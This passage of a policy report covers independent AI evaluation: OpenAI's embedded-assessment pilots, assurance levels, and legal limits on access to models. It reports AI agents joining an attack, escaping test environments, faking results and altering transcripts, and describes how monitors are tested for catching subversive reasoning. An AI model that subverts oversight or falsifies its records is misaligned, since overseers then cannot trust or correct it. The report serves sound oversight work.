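Claims about why the agents acted as they did were much harder to support without access to the main model. With it, the investigators could have restarted an agent from the moment before it joined the attack, deleted one message from its history, and counted how often it still joined. Repeating this with different messages would have shown which ones affected its decision. A transcript records only what the agent did in one run, along with reasoning that may leave out the real cause.

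The seven questions also left out OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident, so the report is not evidence that OpenAI responded well. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before OpenAI published it, or check its claims.

The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They could state whether redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions, and said that none had, apart from those noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response.

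METR also acknowledged that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" while it drafted and edited the report. It stands by its conclusions. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, but object that a company with so much at stake chose both the investigators and what they saw.

METR has since asked for broader terms. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

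### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies promised to let evaluators work alongside their staff for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. Companies had already shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and approved which confidential details it could publish.

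Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access is needed because outside tests have often covered only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using earlier versions internally for months. The Hugging Face incident began during development, so tests of a finished model could not have prevented it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and security, which evaluators cannot see by querying the model.

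GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from an AI governance research organisation, adds that working on site can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security. It recommends that they examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned (pursue the goals their developers intend). It calls for continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months.

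Anthropic was the first company to act on its promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

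Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge is easier to meet than a promise of employee-like access, since a company can work with an evaluator while giving it very little access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot.

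| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records |
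| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. An evaluator can compare checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared, which may help to identify its cause. Outsiders with only API access can usually test only released versions.

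Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four areas of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that Apollo will test in them, and they need different evidence:

- To test whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs the training data and records of how OpenAI scored the model's behaviour. This is a claim about mechanism.
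- To test whether evaluations can provoke subversion, it needs the model and enough time to attack it. A failed search would not show that no attack works.
- To test whether any model attempted subversion during internal use, it needs nearly complete logs, since a random sample could easily miss a handful of attempts.
- To test whether anyone would notice, it can plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors catch. This gives a rate for the planted examples, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

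The agreement with Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, is less like an audit. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward to assess a possible buyer impartially.

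METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring itself.

OpenAI controls most changes to the terms of its agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

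### How the pilot compares with the promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

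These restrictions matter most for process claims. Suppose a monitoring system fails for a week and engineers discuss it on Slack, but nobody mentions it in the official safety documents. An employee might come across the discussion by accident, but an assessor without access to Slack would learn of the failure only if they already suspected it or someone told them.

Apollo's rules make such a conversation harder. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This could easily deter an employee who wants to criticise the company. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

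The dispute over scope became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo could perhaps investigate whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but it could say very little about what OpenAI's models do when staff use them.

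Evaluators have also begun to set their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, which lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, one condition is that evaluators publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce tells developers about security flaws before the public, since attackers could exploit them, but treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately. This distinction seems sensible, because a company has a much stronger reason to ask for time to fix a security hole than to delay a finding that its safety tests are poor.

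Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. It will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. AEF-1 sets a minimum, so an evaluation could meet it and still fall well short of what Altman promised.

### What each assurance level supports

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which can also be used to judge these agreements. The table applies the levels to the claim that no model tried to subvert its developer during internal use, and its conclusions are illustrative.

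| Level | What the auditor has to take on trust | A conclusion it could defend |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of what the company says about its models and practices | "In several weeks of tests, the models we received did not attempt subversion." |
| AAL-2 | That the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | "The internal records we examined contain no attempt." |
| AAL-3 | That the company has not managed an unusually thorough deception | "We checked the records against the systems themselves and would probably have found a concealed attempt." |
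| AAL-4 | That the tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections work | "The company has not hidden anything that would change our conclusion." |

At the lower levels, an auditor can mainly describe a particular system. Higher levels also cover the company's security, staff and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start with AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Some of the people who proposed the levels work for Apollo, METR and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing. However, under the levels, these groups also commit to stating what they could not verify.

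The OpenAI pilot seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Raw reasoning, internal records and checkpoints are the kind of evidence AAL-2 requires, but six weeks is closer to the length of an AAL-1 audit. Apollo's four months would fit AAL-2 better if its access were broad enough. None of the agreements appears to let an assessor independently verify that OpenAI has handed over everything relevant.

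An auditor at AAL-2 trusts the company not to deceive it, but the falsified transcripts at OpenAI suggest that even an honest company can pass on records that its own models have altered. To check claims about what agents did, an auditor at this level may therefore need some of the tamper-evident logging that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-4.

A conclusion at any level can also go out of date within days or weeks, for instance when a company updates a model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. When a pilot ends with a single report, its findings can lapse this way only if someone keeps checking the assumptions after the assessors leave.

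### The case against embedding

Transluce and METR took no fee from OpenAI, but as embedded evaluators they still depended on it. OpenAI controlled their computers, data and working space, and it can decline to invite them again. METR's admission about its judgment calls suggests that this kind of dependence can influence a report even when its writers are careful and the company doesn't pay them. Cotra later argued that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

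The limits on publication can also make the public evidence look better than the full evidence. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If it found serious deception in an internal-only model and none in the released ones, its public report would contain only the reassuring results. The Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete findings, but regulators and the public would not, even though an internal-only model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

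Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo considers the right to describe these limits essential. Describing them protects readers from mistaking a restricted assessment for a complete one, but does not give them the missing evidence.

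Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluators who see everything may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about developing new models. An evaluator can report that a model is unsafe to use internally, but the company decides whether to stop using it. The company can also cite the evaluator's presence as a sign of responsibility and use it to argue against regulation. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight.

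Defenders of embedding can reply that without it, evaluators in the US would usually get less access, since no federal law requires companies to grant it. Outside evaluators have also published findings that cause trouble for the companies that gave them access. In November METR reported on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's development of new models, and according to NPR the report alarmed others in the field and led to calls for regulation. Findings like this deserve more trust than reassuring ones from the same arrangement, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has little reason to exaggerate the company's faults.

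Some of the dependence could be reduced without ending the practice. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and an outside body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. The EU's AI Office is considering similar safeguards for its January workshop. A regulator could also choose the evaluators and receive their unredacted reports, which would make it harder for a company to punish criticism by inviting someone else. OpenAI can still do so under the present agreements. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a deeper assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI may well know what the first report says before it agrees to them.

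## Trade secrets, constitutional rights and other limits on access demands

A company that volunteers access can set the terms, as OpenAI did with its assessors, but one that receives a legal demand can resist only on grounds the law recognises. Some of these grounds bar access, at least for a time, while others narrow it to what the regulator needs. Several restrict only what the regulator may disclose afterwards.

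| Limit | Effect on a regulator's access | Effect on later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality (EU) | Narrows it to what the investigation needs | Makes the authority weigh the harm of revealing a secret |
| Trade secrecy (EU) | None, if the law requires the provider to hand over the material | Restricts it, with exceptions |
| Fourth Amendment (US) | Delays it until the company can have the demand reviewed, and may narrow it | None |
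| Takings clause (US) | Little, if the regulator keeps the material secret | May oblige the government to pay compensation |
| First Amendment (US) | Little for existing records, more for newly written opinions | May block a duty to publish |
| Terms of service | None where a law gives the regulator access, but they can shut out other auditors | May expose an auditor to a claim for breach of contract |

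### What counts as a trade secret in the EU

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/943*) defines a trade secret as information that people in the field do not generally know or have easy access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

The weights of the hiring model would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret, but its training data might not. Margoni and King (2026) argue in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that large web collections such as Common Crawl rarely qualify, because much of the material is open to anyone. A company's method of selecting from such collections is more likely to qualify, as are private datasets it has compiled and guarded, which could include records of past hiring decisions. Vague claims tend to fail, and courts in several EU countries have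 refused to treat "all company information" as a secret.

A provider has no general right to withhold even a genuine trade secret from a regulator. The EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to public authorities for reasons of public interest. If Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand a model's weights, the provider cannot refuse on the grounds of trade secrecy alone.

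Trade secrets limit what companies must tell each other more than what they must tell regulators. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a model company to give information to firms that build on its model, but Margoni and King note that this must not compromise the company's trade secrets. The small firm that sells the résumé-screening system may therefore learn less than a regulator can.

The European Union's directive also protects some people who reveal trade secrets. Courts must dismiss a claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, exposing wrongdoing to protect the public interest, or protecting another interest that the law recognises as legitimate. An engineer who told a journalist that the provider had hidden a six-point gap could rely on this defence, but it gives nobody a right of access, so the journalist could not use it to demand the test results.

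### What authorities must keep confidential

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including source code. Margoni and King read this as a limit on what authorities may pass on that doesn't reduce the provider's duty to disclose. The wording supports their reading, since an authority can only protect information it already has.

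Article 78 allows an authority to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and using its powers. An authority would struggle to show that it strictly needs the weights to estimate the gap between men and women. Its case for getting them would be much stronger if it wanted to know whether the model uses an internal signal for the applicant's sex.

Authorities must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion makes a leak less likely, but it makes the analysis harder to repeat. An authority could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights to check that they were the same if the provider had to produce them again.

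Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for favouring companies and says that merely asserting confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access. Part of this criticism misreads Article 78, which applies the words "strictly necessary" to requests rather than to disclosure. The concern about obstruction is more convincing, because an authority with few staff may drop a demand that could have succeeded in court. Margoni and King similarly warn that courts usually decide whether something is a secret only after a dispute has begun, and that dominant companies can exploit this.

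Article 78 requires authorities to keep information confidential to protect audits, inspections and investigations as well as companies, so authorities have a reason to keep their test résumés secret. An authority could probably still publish the gap it measured, because that figure comes from its own test and reveals very little about how the model works.

### Claiming secrecy against an individual

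The leading ruling on who decides a claim of secrecy is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The company that made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that her credit was good. The company said trade secrecy protected the rest, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret.

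The Court held that if the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the woman may see. A member state cannot replace that case-by-case decision with a general exclusion for trade secrets.

The woman was entitled to an explanation she could understand, and the Court said a complex formula would not qualify. Telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough. A rejected job applicant might similarly learn that two more years of experience would have led to an interview. If true, such an explanation would support a narrow claim about the mechanism behind that one decision.

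An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to provide much more, so that the woman could check its account. The expert's list included the formula, her value for each factor, and scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Those scores could show whether the company applied its rule consistently, but they may contain other people's personal data, which the authority or court would also have to weigh.

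The ruling concerns data protection law and decisions made without human involvement. Margoni and King argue that its reasoning should extend to the AI Act wherever fundamental rights are at stake. This seems plausible, but the Court did not decide it.

### Challenging an EU access decision

A provider that objects to a European Commission demand can first ask for more time. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the provider must give reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.

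The provider can also contest the disclosure of its documents after it hands them over. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make the provider justify its confidentiality claims document by document and supply redacted versions. If the provider does not, the Commission may treat the document as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the provider has a week to object. The Commission must then give a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything, which gives the provider time to go to court.

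A provider that wants to avoid handing over the material has to ask the General Court to annul the access decision and to suspend it in the meantime. One ground is proportionality, which in EU law requires that a measure suit its aim, that no less burdensome measure would work as well, and that the burden not be excessive. A provider that offers a secure API instead of the weights will say that this is less burdensome, but the API works as well only if the Commission can trust its results.

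To get a suspension, the provider would normally have to show that it urgently needs one to avoid serious and irreparable harm. Such harm is easier to show for publication, which destroys a secret permanently, than for disclosure to officials who must keep it confidential. A provider also cannot avoid a fine by prolonging the case until the limitation period expires, because that period pauses while the Court of Justice reviews the Commission's decision.

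### The Fourth Amendment and demands for records

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest records to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it.

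After the ruling, the city could still demand the records with an administrative subpoena. An agency can issue one without a judge's prior approval, and the recipient can challenge it before complying. Courts generally enforce these subpoenas if the agency has authority to investigate, the demand is specific enough, and the material is reasonably relevant.

A demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for a hiring company's bias tests would probably meet this standard, but one for every file about every model might not, and a court could narrow it. The FTC already has to ask a court to enforce its demands, so a company gets the review that Patel requires.

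Unannounced inspections are harder to defend. The Supreme Court allows them without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but in Patel it refused to add hotels to the list. AI companies have a much shorter history of regulation than mining or firearms sales. A law that let officials walk into a data centre and query a model would be legally safer if it required a warrant. Congress could also strengthen the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by letting developers contest a request for weights before penalties of $1 million a day begin.

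### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given test data to a federal agency to register its pesticides and objected when the agency proposed to use and disclose the data.

The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing secrets in data submitted in that period could be a taking. After 1978 the law stated what the agency could use and disclose, and a company that submitted data anyway could not expect more secrecy than the law provided. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only seek compensation, and the Court would not block the disclosure.

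A law on AI audits can therefore avoid much of this problem by stating from the start who will see the material. A model's weights keep nearly all their commercial value if only the regulator sees them, but lose most of it if the regulator publishes them.

xAI has made the takings argument against California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that the law amounts to outright seizure of a trade secret, a claim that he believes no company has ever won. A developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how.

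Hattingh takes xAI's other claim more seriously. To decide it, a court must weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. The law covers models released since January 2022, which helps xAI because a developer cannot retroactively decide to stay out of the California market. Hattingh also accepts that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's needs. But he thinks xAI should have expected some regulation in such a new field.

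In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge faulted xAI for relying on generalisations and hypotheticals. A company that wants to protect a secret may have to describe it to the judge in a confidential filing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and nearby states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

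California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safer from such claims because they exempt trade secrets. But the exemption also means that readers of a published safety framework cannot tell whether a redaction hides a valuable method or an embarrassing test result.

### When disclosure compels speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. California's Assembly Bill 587 required social media companies to tell the state how their terms of service addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. They also had to report figures on the posts they had flagged, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* explains.

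In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that X was likely to win its challenge to these reports. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the court treated the reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Companies sent the reports to the state, so a reporting duty can violate the First Amendment even when the reports go to a government office first.

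Laws that require purely factual statements face an easier test. Under the Supreme Court case Zauderer, the government can generally require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. California can argue that a list of data sources fits this description. xAI argues that California's law deserves stricter review because it targets particular content. The Knight Institute's brief opposing xAI, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that transparency laws help users make informed decisions.

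In autumn 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. By analogy, a duty to publish an impact ratio may be easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk. The analogy is imperfect because companies also dispute which measure of fairness is right.

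A regulator can avoid much of this problem by demanding existing records, running its own test and publishing the result in its own name. The company then has to hand over material but does not have to express a view.

### Federal bills that would override state laws

Even if a state disclosure law survives these challenges, Congress can pre-empt it (override it with federal law). In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would pre-empt such laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

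That wording would threaten California's training data law and Senate Bill 53, as well as New York's RAISE Act. New York City's bias audit law would probably survive, because it regulates how employers use a tool. Colorado's law is a harder case, since it places duties on developers as well as employers.

Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws still applied. If Congress removes state disclosure duties without giving a federal agency comparable access, auditors will be able to support fewer process claims than they can now.

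### Auditors with no legal power

Researchers, journalists and campaign groups usually test a model as ordinary customers, so they must accept the provider's terms of service. These terms often forbid the deliberate attacks that an auditor needs to try. The provider can close a tester's account without a court order.

Account bans can bias an audit as well as stop it. If a provider closes an account after its tenth prohibited prompt, an auditor who needs 3,000 such prompts must open 300 accounts. An auditor who sends milder prompts to avoid a ban will probably underestimate how often the model fails.

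Legal threats can also end a project, because even a defendant who wins has to pay for years of litigation. EPIC's *Amicus X v. Bonta* (2024) gives the example of AlgorithmWatch, which stopped monitoring Instagram in 2021 after threats from Facebook. X Corp. has sued two nonprofits over the scraping of posts for research into hate speech. At a hearing in autumn 2026, Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of X's claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the damages X sought for breach of contract, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

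The Trade Secrets Directive somewhat helps auditors in the EU, because it allows people to learn a secret by testing a publicly available product. A provider may reply that its terms of service forbid such testing, and the directive's wording leaves room for dispute about whether contractual limits matter when the product is public.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-misuse law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious accounts on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal court in Washington held that breaking a site's terms of service would not by itself violate the law. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. An auditor who returns under a new name after a ban, or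 gets past a password, takes a greater legal risk. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether a test for sex bias counts as security research.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test its models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Independent organisations could help decide who qualifies. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that the company may then want to watch evaluators' activity to confirm that they stay within the agreed limits.

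A company's safe-harbour promise cannot bind prosecutors or make an illegal test lawful. Congress or a state could protect researchers more reliably by writing a safe harbour into law. Either kind would make it safer for auditors to collect evidence of failures and estimate failure rates through an API, but neither would give them access to weights or documents.

### The security objection

Security gives providers a stronger argument against sharing weights than commercial secrecy does. A thief could copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model without supervision. Bucknall and colleagues note that the weights are expensive to produce and that governments increasingly treat their protection as a matter of national security.

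Each extra copy of a trade secret adds a place it can be stolen from. If ten organisations each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is almost 10%. The provider can sue a careless auditor, but that won't make the leaked information secret again.

This is a good reason to limit copies but a weaker reason to refuse inspection, because evaluators can work on site or through restricted tools that keep the weights on the provider's servers. To address the risk that logits reveal part of a model's design, Bucknall and colleagues suggest contracts and perhaps software that detects the systematic queries needed to extract this information.

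Regulators can also reduce the risk to trade secrets. The European Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and it can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect secrets.

### Why evaluators need privacy too

Restricted tools protect the provider's secrets but expose the evaluator's. If every test runs on the provider's computers, the provider can see the questions. It may train the next model on them, even by accident, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model handles new questions. Tests of dangerous abilities may also contain information that could help an attacker.

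Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the corresponding sets for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

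In the hiring audit, the first overlap might contain the model's activations, and the second the record of the auditor's queries. The provider wants that record to check that nobody is trying to extract the model.

An auditor may need to hide its method as well as its data. If the provider knows that the auditor will measure only the share of qualified women the model advances, the provider can score 100% by having the model advance every woman, qualified or not. An auditor would notice this if it also measured how many unqualified women the model advanced.

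Some providers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify that a provider keeps its promise. They report that the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions because commercial APIs might leak the fully private one. They also find that most proposals for secure audits protect only the model's owner, including one that requires the owner to read and approve all the auditor's code.

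One proposed solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test and tells the provider and the evaluator only what each needs to know. Both would have to trust the intermediary, and the provider would have to give up some control. Secure hardware could play a similar role, although an early demonstration revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

Auditors may find more problems if the provider knows how they plan to test its model. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond that the provider could instead give evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew, but their findings would be more independent. A regulator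 could combine the two approaches by asking the provider for advice before the audit and keeping the final questions secret.
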